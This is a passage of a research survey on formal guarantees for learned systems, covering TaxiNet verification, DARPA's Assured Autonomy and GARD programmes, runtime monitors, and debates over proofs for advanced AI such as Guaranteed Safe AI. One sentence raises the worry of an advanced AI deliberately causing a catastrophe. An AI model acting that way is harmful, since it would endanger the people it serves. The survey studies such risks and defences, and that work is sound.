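Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated the probability of failure from a record of the network's mistakes. Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions and headings. The researchers sorted positions into five bins and headings into three, and counted how often the network's estimate fell in each bin. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives the edges of such bins. A position is central if it is within 1.6 metres of the line, and a heading is straight if it is within about 11.7 degrees. More than 8 metres or 35 degrees counts as failure. The network's heading estimate was in the right bin for only 67.5% of the images with a straight heading.

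These frequencies replace both the camera and the network. The result is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. At each step the model draws an estimate at random, using the frequencies for the aircraft's true bin. The controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead, which determines the next bin. PRISM, a program for analysing such models, computes the probability of reaching a failure within a given number of steps.

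The published tables are small enough to calculate part of this by hand. An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight has a 27% chance of an unnecessary right turn. It then has a 20% chance of going straight instead of correcting, and a 17% chance of doing so again, which takes it off the taxiway. Multiplying these gives about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway this way. The same sequence to the left adds almost nothing.

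Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, which checks values inside the network for patterns that had accompanied large errors on other images. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. The guard rejected 18% of the images. When the frequencies are calculated from the remaining images, the chance of leaving the taxiway in three moves falls to about 0.4%.

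The frequencies are estimates from a finite sample, so the researchers also computed confidence intervals, but within two hours they could do this for no more than three moves. A more serious weakness is that the model draws an independent error at every step. A shadow or a crossing runway produces similar errors for several seconds, and lasting errors are the ones that take an aircraft off the runway. A second photograph taken a moment later may also mislead the network in the same way as the first. The true risk could therefore be well above the calculated risk, even if the images are representative, as the analysis assumes.

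*SAVER* (2024) avoids this assumption by sampling complete simulated runs. In one of its tests, the aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and random noise corrupted each small image. After 100 metres of taxiing, the probability that the aircraft was within 1 metre of the line was below the required 90%.

### Replacing the camera with a network

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried to prove that the aircraft would never leave the runway. (Sydney Katz, who co-led this study, is a different researcher from Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.) They used Julian and colleagues' small network. A verifier needs an uncertainty set, which here would be every image that looks like a runway. Nobody can write that set down as a list of inequalities, so the team trained a second network to produce the images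 and verified the two networks together.

1. **Train the image generator.** The researchers collected 10,000 X-Plane images along 200 metres of runway, each with its position and heading. They used these to train a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network tries to tell them from the originals. The generator's inputs are the position, the heading and two latent variables, numbers that stand for anything else that changes the picture, such as where the dashes fall. Verifiers could not handle this generator, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 units to imitate it.
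2. **Join the networks.** The generator's output is the controller's input. Together they form one network with four inputs, while the controller alone has 128.
3. **Split the state space.** A grid of 128 by 128 cells covers positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees. Each cell is about 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees.
4. **Bound the steering in each cell.** A verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles, φ_min and φ_max, over every position and heading in the cell and every permitted value of the latent variables.
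5. **Find the next cells.** The equations of motion then give a box that contains every possible next state:

$$p' \in \big[\,p_{\min}+v\Delta t\sin\theta_{\min},\;\; p_{\max}+v\Delta t\sin\theta_{\max}\,\big]$$

$$\theta' \in \Big[\,\theta_{\min}+\tfrac{v}{L}\Delta t\tan\phi_{\min},\;\; \theta_{\max}+\tfrac{v}{L}\Delta t\tan\phi_{\max}\,\Big]$$

6. **Work back from failure.** The program marks every cell more than 10 metres from the centreline as unsafe. It then marks every cell whose box touches a marked cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. From any unmarked cell, the aircraft provably stays on the runway.

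The proof succeeded when the aircraft started anywhere across the runway with a reasonably small heading error. It was inconclusive when the aircraft started near an edge and pointed outwards, in which case it probably has too little time to turn.

The same boxes can also be used to compute which cells the aircraft can reach as time moves forward. The starting set covered every position on the runway and every heading within 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region around the centreline and then stopped changing, so the aircraft reaches that region and stays there.

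### What the proof depends on

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. To check how well these represent real images, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. In the worst match, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle. This test measures how closely the generator can match the training images, but even a small difference can still be harmful. Julian and colleagues' smallest successful disturbance changed each of 128 pixels by 0.028, a Euclidean distance of about 0.32, whereas turning a single black pixel white is a distance of 1. Although the attack and the proof concern the same network, they don't contradict each other, because the proof doesn't cover such disturbances.

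The researchers also narrowed the set after seeing their first results. Latent variables near the ends of their range from −1 to 1 often produced images with visible flaws, so they cut the range to ±0.8. Their measure of coverage hardly changed, but the step shows how much the guarantee depends on the designer's choices. They left other weather and times of day to future work, although these conditions caused many of the failures that Fremont and colleagues found.

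Reducing the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels doesn't weaken the proof for this controller, because the controller receives only the reduced image. But the proof does not apply to Boeing's network, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 values.

| Study | Network | What may vary | Failure | What the method can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and colleagues | Small | Every pixel, slightly | Over 10 m off | That a failure exists |
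| Fremont and colleagues | Boeing's design | Weather, time, starting point | Over 1.5 m off after 10 s | That failures exist, and why |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Boeing's | Random estimation errors | Over 8 m or 35° off | How likely failure is, if errors are independent |
| Katz and colleagues | Small | Latent variables | Over 10 m off | That no generated images cause failure |

### Composition and unrolling

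The boxes in step 5 are larger than necessary. If the network's estimates are exact, the heading changes over one second from θ to about 0.56θ − 0.74p, which varies by 0.39 degrees across one cell. The method instead adds the full range of headings to the full range of steering angles, as if any heading could occur with any steering angle, and gets a range of 0.80 degrees. Rounding each box outwards to whole cells enlarges it again, and both errors accumulate from step to step.

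Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced both sources of error. Composition analyses the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as one function, so the calculation preserves which steering angle goes with which state. Unrolling joins two or more control periods into one larger network, so the program rounds to whole cells less often. Their first attempt, with alpha-beta-CROWN, failed because its early bounds on the steering angle were so loose that the angle's tangent became infinite. They switched to an exact method for ReLU networks, combined with a linear approximation of the motion and a bound on the approximation error.

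Starting from one cell, the original method found 55 reachable cells after two steps. Composition alone reduced this to 40, and adding two-step unrolling brought it to 25. The final region around the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 383 and then 240. The improvement matters most when the margin is small. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method could no longer prove that the aircraft stayed on the runway, but both new versions could. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step version could prove this.

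Computing time rose from 51 machine-hours for one-step analysis to 3,955 for two steps, because each extra step adds another copy of the network and two more latent variables. The joined network has since become a test for other verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark in which verifiers check whether the network's output stays close to that of a simpler, piecewise linear model.

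### Better substitutes for the camera

Later work has concentrated on the generator. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the looseness in the computed ranges to the generator's latent variables. These variables have no physical meaning, so their correct range is unknown, and a cautiously wide range admits images that no camera would produce. They removed the variables and trained a network that produces exactly one image for each state. This made the computed ranges 1.9 to 69 times narrower on a car-braking system and three standard control problems. They did not test the method on TaxiNet.

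Using one image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather, which accounted for many of TaxiNet's errors. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latent variables but ties each one to a physical quantity, so a range of values corresponds to a range of real conditions that an engineer can judge. Its smallest model has 50,000 parameters and had a typical pixel error of 0.037 on held-out taxiing images, compared with 0.041 for Katz and colleagues' ReLU generator, which has 232,000 parameters.

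Akinwande and colleagues ran their verifier on the car-braking system rather than repeating the taxiing proof. Cai and colleagues had left about 39% of that system's 10,000 cells undecided. Using the same generator, Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. They trained and tested their own image models only on simulated pictures, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects such a model to the camera it replaces.

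## Who brought the fields together: programmes, conferences and research groups

Aircraft engineers, verification researchers and machine learning researchers all worked on TaxiNet, largely because DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme paid them to work on the same aircraft. The programme was one of several attempts between 2016 and 2022 to get separate fields to cooperate.

### From Verified AI to Assured Autonomy

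Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry set out the research problem in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* in 2016, before DARPA funded work on it. They published a revised version in *Communications of the ACM* in 2022. The paper names five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, making verification fast enough, and designing systems to be correct from the start. It recommends specifying the behaviour of the whole system first. An engineer who cannot define a pedestrian can still require a car to keep a minimum distance from obstacles, and then work out what the perception network must get right for the car to do so.

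Sandeep Neema, who managed the Assured Autonomy programme, presented it to prospective bidders in August 2017. His presentation, *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), cited an estimate that testing autonomous vehicles in the traditional way would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Engineers normally argue that a machine is safe by writing an assurance case, a chain of reasoning from evidence, such as test results, to a claim about safety. For a learned component, Neema proposed "conditional evidence", which counts only while certain conditions hold. A monitor checks those conditions while the machine runs, and a guard intervenes if they fail. The designer's proof thus covers an uncertainty set, and the monitor checks for signs that the machine has left it. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's testing office, calls this "continual assurance".

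Neema's illustrative targets included verifying systems with 100 dimensions and four to six learned components by the third phase. Existing methods could handle a little over ten dimensions and no learned components. Other targets were to limit monitoring to 10% of the machine's computing resources and to cut the number of physical trials to a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000.

DARPA also organised the programme so that the fields had to meet. Some teams supplied vehicles and test problems. Other teams developed the tools for verification, monitoring and assurance cases, and had to plan how to apply them to those vehicles. No organisation could do both. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes what they demonstrated after the first 18 months:

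| Vehicle | Supplied or evaluated by | Tools from | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | Boeing | Berkeley, Collins Aerospace, SGT | Steered around an obstacle, and stopped when something obscured the camera |
| Polaris MRZR military vehicle | US Army | HRL Laboratories | Told the ground from obstacles in laser scans |
| Underwater vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania | Inspected structures on the seabed without a map |

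The aircraft work came from several groups. Collins Aerospace, Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota together put a simulated defect into the learned component of Boeing's taxiing system to show that their monitor would step in. Berkeley contributed VerifAI, the toolkit used to test TaxiNet under different weather and shadows. Seshia also took part in those tests, which directly connects the 2016 agenda to work on an aircraft.

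DARPA claimed that the aircraft teams' technologies were "provably enhancing system safety", but gave no failure rates and no results for any of Neema's targets. Neema said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technologies. The published TaxiNet studies are better evidence of what the programme achieved, and in them the prototype still failed often.

### GARD promised guarantees and measured attacks

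In February 2019 DARPA announced a second programme, this one on adversarial examples. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) describes an arms race in which attackers kept winning, and attributes this partly to a lack of theory. DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack. One group of researchers was to develop theory, including algorithms "with performance bounds explicitly dependent on threat scenarios". A second was to develop general defences, and a third, which had to be independent of the others, was to build a testbed.

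DARPA's main measures of success, however, depended on attacks. Let N be a system's accuracy without an attack, P its accuracy under attack without a defence, M its accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B the same with an existing defence such as adversarial training. The two measures were

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

The first is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The second is the ratio of that recovery to the existing defence's recovery. If N is 95%, P is 5%, M is 77% and B is 41%, they are 0.8 and 2.

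For images, the targets on the two measures rose from 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase to 0.95 and 3 in the last. In this example, even a perfect defence would score only 2.5 on the second measure. A score of 3 is possible only if the existing defence recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy. For sound and video, the final target on that measure was 100, which is possible only if the existing defence recovers less than 1%.

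No score on these measures could guarantee robustness, because M covers only the attacks that someone tried. DARPA also relied entirely on published attacks and ruled out work on new ones. A year earlier, Athalye and colleagues had recommended designing a new attack for every new defence. DARPA's rules partly met this recommendation, because the testbed team was to add attacks as they appeared in the literature and adapt them to each scenario.

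All the resources that DARPA (2021) announced in December 2021 were for testing. Armory is a platform that runs defences against known attacks under repeatable conditions. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. APRICOT is a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in the real world. Google Research contributed defences it knew to be broken, so researchers could practise finding the faults. Bruce Draper, who ran GARD by then, compared the project to cryptography, where letting outsiders attack a system has improved the technology.

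DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, still gives theoretical foundations as an aim and lists these tools, but it doesn't mention any theorem or bound. That is weak evidence that there were none, since the theory teams had to publish their findings as papers. Still, GARD's most visible legacy is better testing, which was worth having after so many published evaluations had failed in 2018 but falls short of the guarantees referred to in the programme's full name, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception.

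### DeepMind's agenda and the first L4DC

DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, whose interval bounds did well on MNIST, had seven members working on the same problems. In March 2019 Kohli and colleagues published its agenda. They used the programmer's definition of a bug, which is any behaviour that doesn't match the specification. The group planned to search for such behaviour, train systems to avoid it, and try to prove that none was left.

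The group also searched for failures beyond images, in systems trained by reinforcement learning. They trained a second model to predict from experience which situations would make the first one fail, and concentrated the tests there. This let them find in minutes failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. In another experiment, a system that matched people on average at finding its way through three-dimensional mazes failed completely on some very simple ones. The group also wanted to extend proofs to other requirements, such as consistency with the laws of physics.

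Two months later, on 30 and 31 May, control theorists and machine learning researchers met at MIT for the first conference on Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC). Ali Jadbabaie of MIT, one of the organisers, said in the MIT News article *IDSS hosts inaugural Learning for Dynamics and Control conference* that the organisers had felt a need to bring machine learning, robotics and control together. Benjamin Recht of Berkeley, another organiser, said in his opening remarks that researchers in these fields had "all converged on a very similar set of research problems and challenges". The National Science Foundation and the research offices of the US Air Force, Navy and Army funded the conference.

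In their statement of purpose for L4DC, the organisers wrote that control theorists, who traditionally start from a model, would have to rethink their foundations now that data were plentiful. They said machine learning researchers would have to go beyond recognising patterns and deal with systems that change over time. The organisers hoped to "create a new community of people that think rigorously across the disciplines".

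The L4DC (2019) programme lists 19 speakers, several of whom had written papers covered in earlier sections. Claire Tomlin, who had worked on the quadrotor's supervisor, talked about safe learning in robotics. Sham Kakade presented a no-regret algorithm for control. Zico Kolter, whose work includes certified training and randomised smoothing, explained how to make neural networks obey constraints. Dorsa Sadigh, of the Verified AI agenda, spoke about roads shared by people and autonomous vehicles.

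### Shared people, shared methods and missing counts

Recht's remark is about convergence, which means that the fields had arrived at similar problems separately. The conference could help them exchange methods afterwards, but it can't explain work that was already finished. Other evidence of contact comes from the authorship of papers:

| Researcher | Worked on | Also worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang | Semidefinite certificates for MNIST | Group DRO |
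| Elan Rosenfeld | Randomised smoothing | The limits of invariant risk minimisation |
| Russ Tedrake | Verification by mixed-integer programming | Robot control |
| Benjamin Recht | The linear-quadratic regulator | Natural shifts in image classification |
| Mykel Kochenderfer | Reluplex | Stress tests of TaxiNet |

These examples weren't chosen at random, so they show that people moved between fields but not how many did. A shared author doesn't prove that a method moved too, but some methods clearly did. Chang and colleagues used a verification solver to check their Lyapunov functions, and Herceg and Antunes brought Wasserstein sets into control.

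Teaching material also shows contact between the fields. Mądry, known for a defence without proof, and Kolter, known for provable defences, gave a joint tutorial called *Adversarial Robustness* in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In course slides at MIT CSAIL, Mądry recommended formal verification "where feasible" and cited Reluplex, mixed-integer programming, and Wong and Kolter's method.

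Causal inference seems to have had less contact with control. None of the 19 speakers at the first L4DC had written any of the causal papers in the section on Coloured MNIST, and the organisers' list of topics doesn't include causality. Anchor regression and robust control both protect against bounded disturbances, but that similarity alone isn't evidence that either influenced the other.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of citations between the fields before and after 2019 with the growth of machine learning as a whole, though this would be the obvious way to measure how far the fields came together. There are impressions instead. Martineau (2018), for example, wrote in *3Q* that building guarantees into AI had "nearly become a branch of machine learning in its own right".

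In 2017 Mądry and his colleagues traced their formula for adversarial training to Wald and to robust optimisation. He compared it with robust control in September 2023, when he was a keynote speaker at a workshop on automated vehicles held by NIST, the US standards institute (NIST, 2023). In his slides, *Robust ML*, he calls robust control "a powerful lens" for turning machine learning models into reliable components, and gives adversarial training and certification as examples. The slides show that he found the comparison useful, but not that adversarial training came from control.

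Mądry then argued against relying on certification. It needs an explicit specification, and he doubted that anyone could write one for the changes a vision system encounters, such as weather, the time of day or the colour of a ship's hull. Writing a full specification would also defeat the purpose of machine learning, which people use for tasks they can't specify. He proposed "monitoring (& auditing)—not certification". He wanted tools that find consistent mistakes, such as a classifier's trouble with cats outdoors, and trace a prediction to the training examples behind it.

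Neema's design for Assured Autonomy suggests that engineers can use proof and monitoring together, because the monitor checks the conditions that the proof assumes. Someone still has to specify those conditions, so monitoring reduces the specification problem but doesn't remove it.

### The response from AI safety researchers

Researchers who worried about far more capable AI noticed DeepMind's agenda within weeks. Wiblin and Harris (2019) published a long interview with Kohli, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, on the careers site 80,000 Hours. When they asked whether it would be possible to formally verify safety, Kohli said a more pertinent question was whether people could specify what they want.

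Rohin Shah summarised the interview with Kohli in *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an item in his widely read Alignment Newsletter. Kohli thinks safety is part of building any good AI system, and that programmers have faced similar problems before. They accept bugs in most software but use testing and formal verification for critical systems such as traffic lights. He thinks machine learning now needs its own versions of those techniques.

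Shah liked the analogy but doubted that it would hold. Mistakes with traffic lights can do great harm, but he guessed that engineers can write down the safety rules the lights must obey. Mistakes with advanced AI could do even more harm, and nobody can formally specify what people want. He thought this made advanced AI different in kind from earlier engineering problems, and that Kohli would disagree.

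Kohli and colleagues proposed systems that start from a partial specification written by people and learn the rest from people's evaluations of how the systems behave. This would help where people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. But a learned specification, like any other learned model, can be wrong. A proof that the system satisfies it would not bound the gap between the specification and what people want.

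One of the ten ACAS Xu properties was badly chosen even though the networks were small, which supports Shah's worry about much broader systems. But verification exposed the mistake. As Kohli hoped, alternating between proving and correcting can improve a specification, as long as people can recognise a wrong one when they see its consequences.

Some AI safety researchers were developing worst-case guarantees of their own. The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter describes work by Vanessa Kosoy on environments with traps, states that permanently reduce what a learning program can achieve. No program can guarantee low regret in every such environment, since it may fall into a trap while exploring. Doing nothing also leads to high regret. If the best policy earns 2 per step and inaction earns 0, the regret after T steps is 2T.

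Kosoy proved that a guarantee is possible if the program can hand control to an advisor who always avoids traps and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The advisor's role is much like that of the quadrotor's supervisor, though the newsletter contains no evidence that one idea came from the other. Shah found the framework interesting but worried more about an AI system causing a catastrophe on purpose than by accident.

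Chongli Qin, a member of DeepMind's group, also addressed this audience in a talk, *Ensuring safety and consistency*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. She argued for training systems to satisfy specifications, such as resisting adversarial examples and obeying physical laws.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Five years after that exchange, David Dalrymple and colleagues revived the idea of proof for advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper is connected to the earlier work through its co-authors, who include Seshia and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex.

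The British research funder ARIA took up the approach in a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The plan was for advanced AI to help build models, specifications and proofs for particular tasks. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only where such a proof existed.

A software developer objected to several such proposals in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The speaker did not oppose formal methods and had maintained Hypothesis, a library that about a million programmers use to test whether their code has the properties they want. The first objection was that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and that a proof treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers would be irrelevant.

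This objection is strong against proofs about a whole language model, since even a small one is over ten times the size of VGGNet-16, the image classifier in the verification competition. It is weaker against ARIA's plan, because the proof could cover a smaller controller or a single proposed action instead of the model that produced it.

The speaker's second objection, which applies to both, is that a proof relative to a world model doesn't show that the world model is right, so that still has to be established. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that each product is safe for people. According to the speaker, this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

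The TaxiNet proofs have the same weakness on a small scale, because nobody has proved that the image generator they rely on matches the camera. The speaker would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would. Threat modelling also depends on people thinking of the right dangers, but it doesn't produce a certificate that readers might think proves more than it does.

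The third objection concerned a milder proposal, having AI write formally verified software. The speaker supported this but didn't think it could replace work on AI safety, since machine learning will outperform explicit programs on many tasks and people will keep using it for them. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI have still followed verified software closely. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) covered *CLEVER*, a benchmark in which language models must write programs with proofs that the Lean proof checker accepts. Models at the time struggled with it. The problem of specification came up here too, as the benchmark's designers took care to exclude specifications that a trivial program could satisfy.

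### The programmes and meetings that followed

After GARD, DARPA called for AI that combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning to make it robust and trustworthy. Military Aerospace's *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* covers another call, for a programme named CLARA, and says that the agency's researchers still consider machine learning weak on assurance because it is hard to explain. These calls have much the same aim as Assured Autonomy, but they may not have grown out of its results.

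L4DC became an annual conference. In June 2026 it shared the University of Southern California campus, meals and social events with NeuS, a conference on combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning and formal methods. Julia Cohen (2026), in *USC Brings the World's Control and AI Researchers to Campus*, reports that hundreds of researchers came. Stephen Tu, who had worked on the LQR studies with Recht, was one of L4DC's programme chairs. Alessandro Abate, a keynote speaker and another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, said that he works where learning, control and reasoning meet and that holding the two events together seemed natural to him. L4DC also added a panel with people from aerospace, autonomous trucking and commercial robotics, which Tu said would help keep the research connected to practical problems.

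Armando Solar-Lezama, a programme chair of NeuS, told Cohen that learning-based approaches "can't really guarantee anything". This is a fair description of most learned systems in use, which are far larger than the ACAS Xu networks and have no formal specification to check them against. It is not literally true, because the ACAS Xu networks also learned from data and their properties have been formally proved.

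## What the cases share and where they differ

The ACAS Xu proofs are guarantees in the strictest sense. In the other seven cases, researchers used the word "guarantee" for results that assume more, or that hold only with some probability or with unlimited data. All eight cases fit the min-max formula from the first section, but the formula does not specify what the uncertainty set contains, who chooses it or what they need to know to choose it.

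### Eight guarantees side by side

In the table, a deterministic guarantee always holds if its assumptions are true. A probabilistic guarantee has a small chance of failing, and an asymptotic one is exact only with unlimited data or training time. The Waterbirds row describes group DRO, and the TaxiNet row describes the proof that used an image generator.

| Case | What varies | Who or what sets the range | What must be known beforehand | Kind of guarantee | What it covers |
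|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Five flight measurements | The engineers who write each property | The network's weights | Deterministic, apart from rounding | One finished network |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Every pixel, by up to ε | The researcher who picks ε | The weights, and the right label of each test image | Deterministic | One finished network, trained to be easy to verify |
| ImageNet | The image, up to a Euclidean distance R | The designer picks the noise, and the votes determine R | Only the classifier's answers | Probabilistic, over the program's own random draws | One smoothed classifier, image by image |
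| Waterbirds | The mix of four groups | Whoever defines the groups | A group label for every training image | Asymptotic, and only for convex losses | A training method |
| Coloured MNIST | Interventions on the inputs | The training environments and the analyst | Each example's environment, and assumptions about causes | Asymptotic for linear models, none for the image network | A training method |
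| LQR | The matrices A and B | The data, through the estimation error | That the system is linear, and how strong the noise is | Probabilistic, over the trials | A design method and the controllers it produces |
| Quadrotor | The disturbance at every moment | The engineer at first, then the flight data | The equations of motion | Deterministic if the range is right | A supervisor, whatever controller it supervises |
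| TaxiNet | The images a generator can produce | The generator's designers | The weights of both networks, and the equations of motion | Deterministic for generated images | One finished network in its loop |

The deterministic proofs need the most inside knowledge, either a network's weights or a machine's equations of motion. Smoothing needs only the classifier's answers.

Anyone with the weights can recheck a guarantee for a finished network. The guarantees for the two training methods in the table don't extend to deep networks, so the networks actually trained on Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST, the two cases closest to everyday distribution shift, have the weakest guarantees.

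Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, sorts provable defences into deterministic and probabilistic ones, but "probabilistic" covers several different risks. If an ImageNet certificate is false because of unlucky random draws, the operator can draw again. If an LQR controller is unsafe because the trials were unrepresentative, it stays unsafe for as long as anyone uses it. The quadrotor's estimated range may be wrong in some states, so the danger depends on where it flies.

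### One predictor, several worst cases

A small example shows how much the choice of set matters. Suppose a linear predictor whose weights have length 1 gets one of two test points exactly right and misses the other by 2. Its mean squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

| What an adversary may do | Largest mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Change the mix of the two examples | 4 |
| Move each input by up to 1 | 5 |
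| Move the inputs, with a mean squared distance of up to 1 | 5.83 |
| Move the inputs, with a mean distance of up to 1 | No limit |
| Set an input that the predictor uses to any value | No limit |

The worst mix consists entirely of the second example, with an error of 4. Moving an input by 1 in the direction of the weights changes the prediction by 1, so the misses grow to 1 and 3, and the average squared error rises to (1 + 9)/2 = 5.

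A limit on the mean squared distance defines a Wasserstein-2 ball, here with a radius of 1. The adversary can share this budget unevenly. It does best to leave the first example alone and move the second by √2, or about 1.41. The miss becomes 3.41 and the error 5.83. For a ball of radius ρ and weights w, the general formula is

$$\big(\sqrt{\text{MSE}}+\rho\lVert w\rVert\big)^2$$

where MSE is the error without a shift. If the limit applies to the plain average distance (a Wasserstein-1 ball), the adversary can move 1% of the data by 100. That alone adds about 100 to the error, and moving a smaller share further adds more.

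The designer's best response also depends on the set. Shorter weights help against moved inputs, and minimising the formula above amounts to regression with a penalty on the length of the weights. Anderson and colleagues credit El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) with an equivalence of this kind. Such a penalty gives no direct protection against a changed mix, where only the misses matter. The weight on an input must be exactly zero to protect against an unlimited intervention on that input.

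None of these sets describes a closed loop. Suppose a controller removes 10% of its error at every step while a disturbance d of up to 1 adds to it:

$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + d_t$$

If the disturbance always pushes in the same direction, the error approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it changes direction at every step, the error settles at about 0.53. As with TaxiNet's steering errors, a limit on each step does not determine how far the system can drift. Prediction can also create feedback loops. Anderson and colleagues describe *performative prediction*, in which decisions based on a model change the environment until the model no longer fits it. One example is the speech recogniser whose dissatisfied users leave.

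### Arguments that recur

Some of the connections between the cases are exact. Moving every input by at most ε is a Wasserstein shift in which the limit applies to the largest distance moved instead of the average. This fits the view, reported by Anderson and colleagues, that distributional robustness generalises adversarial robustness. Wong and Kolter used duality to bound the worst case for images, and Sinha and colleagues also used it for distributions.

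Causal sets extend without limit in the directions of the interventions and not at all in other directions, so a ball around the training data cannot match one at any radius. Anchor regression comes closest to an intermediate case, because its set is bounded like a ball but stretched in the directions in which the training environments differed.

Between 2021 and 2023, four papers tried to combine sets or methods from different cases. The question for each is whether it transferred a theorem from one field to another, or only a tool or a shared word.

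### Limiting an intervention

Broad DRO sets contain shifts that could never happen, and causal sets contain interventions far stronger than anyone will meet. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, proposed using only the shifts that belong to both. An expert draws a causal graph and marks the variables Z that may change from place to place, such as the age of a hospital's patients. The set then contains every distribution Q of the form

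$$Q = \nu(Z)\,P(V\setminus Z \mid Z), \qquad D(\nu\,\|\,P(Z)) \le \delta$$

where V stands for all the variables, P is the training distribution and ν is the new distribution of Z. Everything else keeps its old relation to Z, and the divergence limit δ determines how far Z itself may shift.

The formula contains no causal terms, so one can compute the worst case from ordinary data. This assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the measured ones, and that the shifting variables have no causes among the measured ones. The prediction problem then becomes one that Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong had already solved with their less conservative form of DRO, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A short theorem makes the connection, but Singh and colleagues mainly borrowed an existing method, using a causal graph as a principled way to decide which variables to include. They then extended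 the method to a new problem, using records of one treatment policy to estimate how well a different policy would work in a new population.

The assumption about causes rules out the kind of shift that made Coloured MNIST hard. In that dataset, the colour depends on the label, just as the doctor's blood reading depends on the illness. The combined set can therefore represent a hospital with higher toxin doses, but not one with a faulty machine.

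In a simulation of sepsis treatment, discharge scored 1 and death −1. A policy's estimated value was −0.04 with no allowance for a shift, −0.94 with DRO over the patient's whole state, and −0.66 when only the behaviour of glucose levels could change. The last estimate is less pessimistic than the second, but Singh and colleagues did not compare it with the policy's actual value after a shift, so we can't conclude that it is more accurate.

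A test on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, is better evidence. The records of 5,528 patients include each patient's correct dose, so the researchers could check how well each method predicted a dosing policy's accuracy in populations with a different racial mix. The mean squared error was about 0.7 for DRO over all variables and 0.1 for a method that ignored the shift, and the combined set did better than both. In a simulation with very large shifts, however, DRO over all variables performed best because the combined set was too small.

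### From one image to a population

Randomised smoothing certifies one image at a time. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, extended its central argument to whole distributions. Their classifier adds noise to each input once and classifies the result, with no vote. Suppose a shift moves the inputs by an average distance of at most ε without changing their labels. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, accuracy can change by at most

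$$\psi(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the error function. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the loss of accuracy is at most 19.7 percentage points.

The proof starts from two noise clouds a distance d apart. The probability of any event, including a correct answer, differs between them by at most ψ(d). The curve ψ flattens as d grows, so an adversary who moves a few inputs a long way cannot exceed the bound for moving every input by the average distance. A limit on the average distance is therefore enough here, where a wrong answer counts as one error however far the input has moved. The same kind of limit gave no protection in the example with squared errors.

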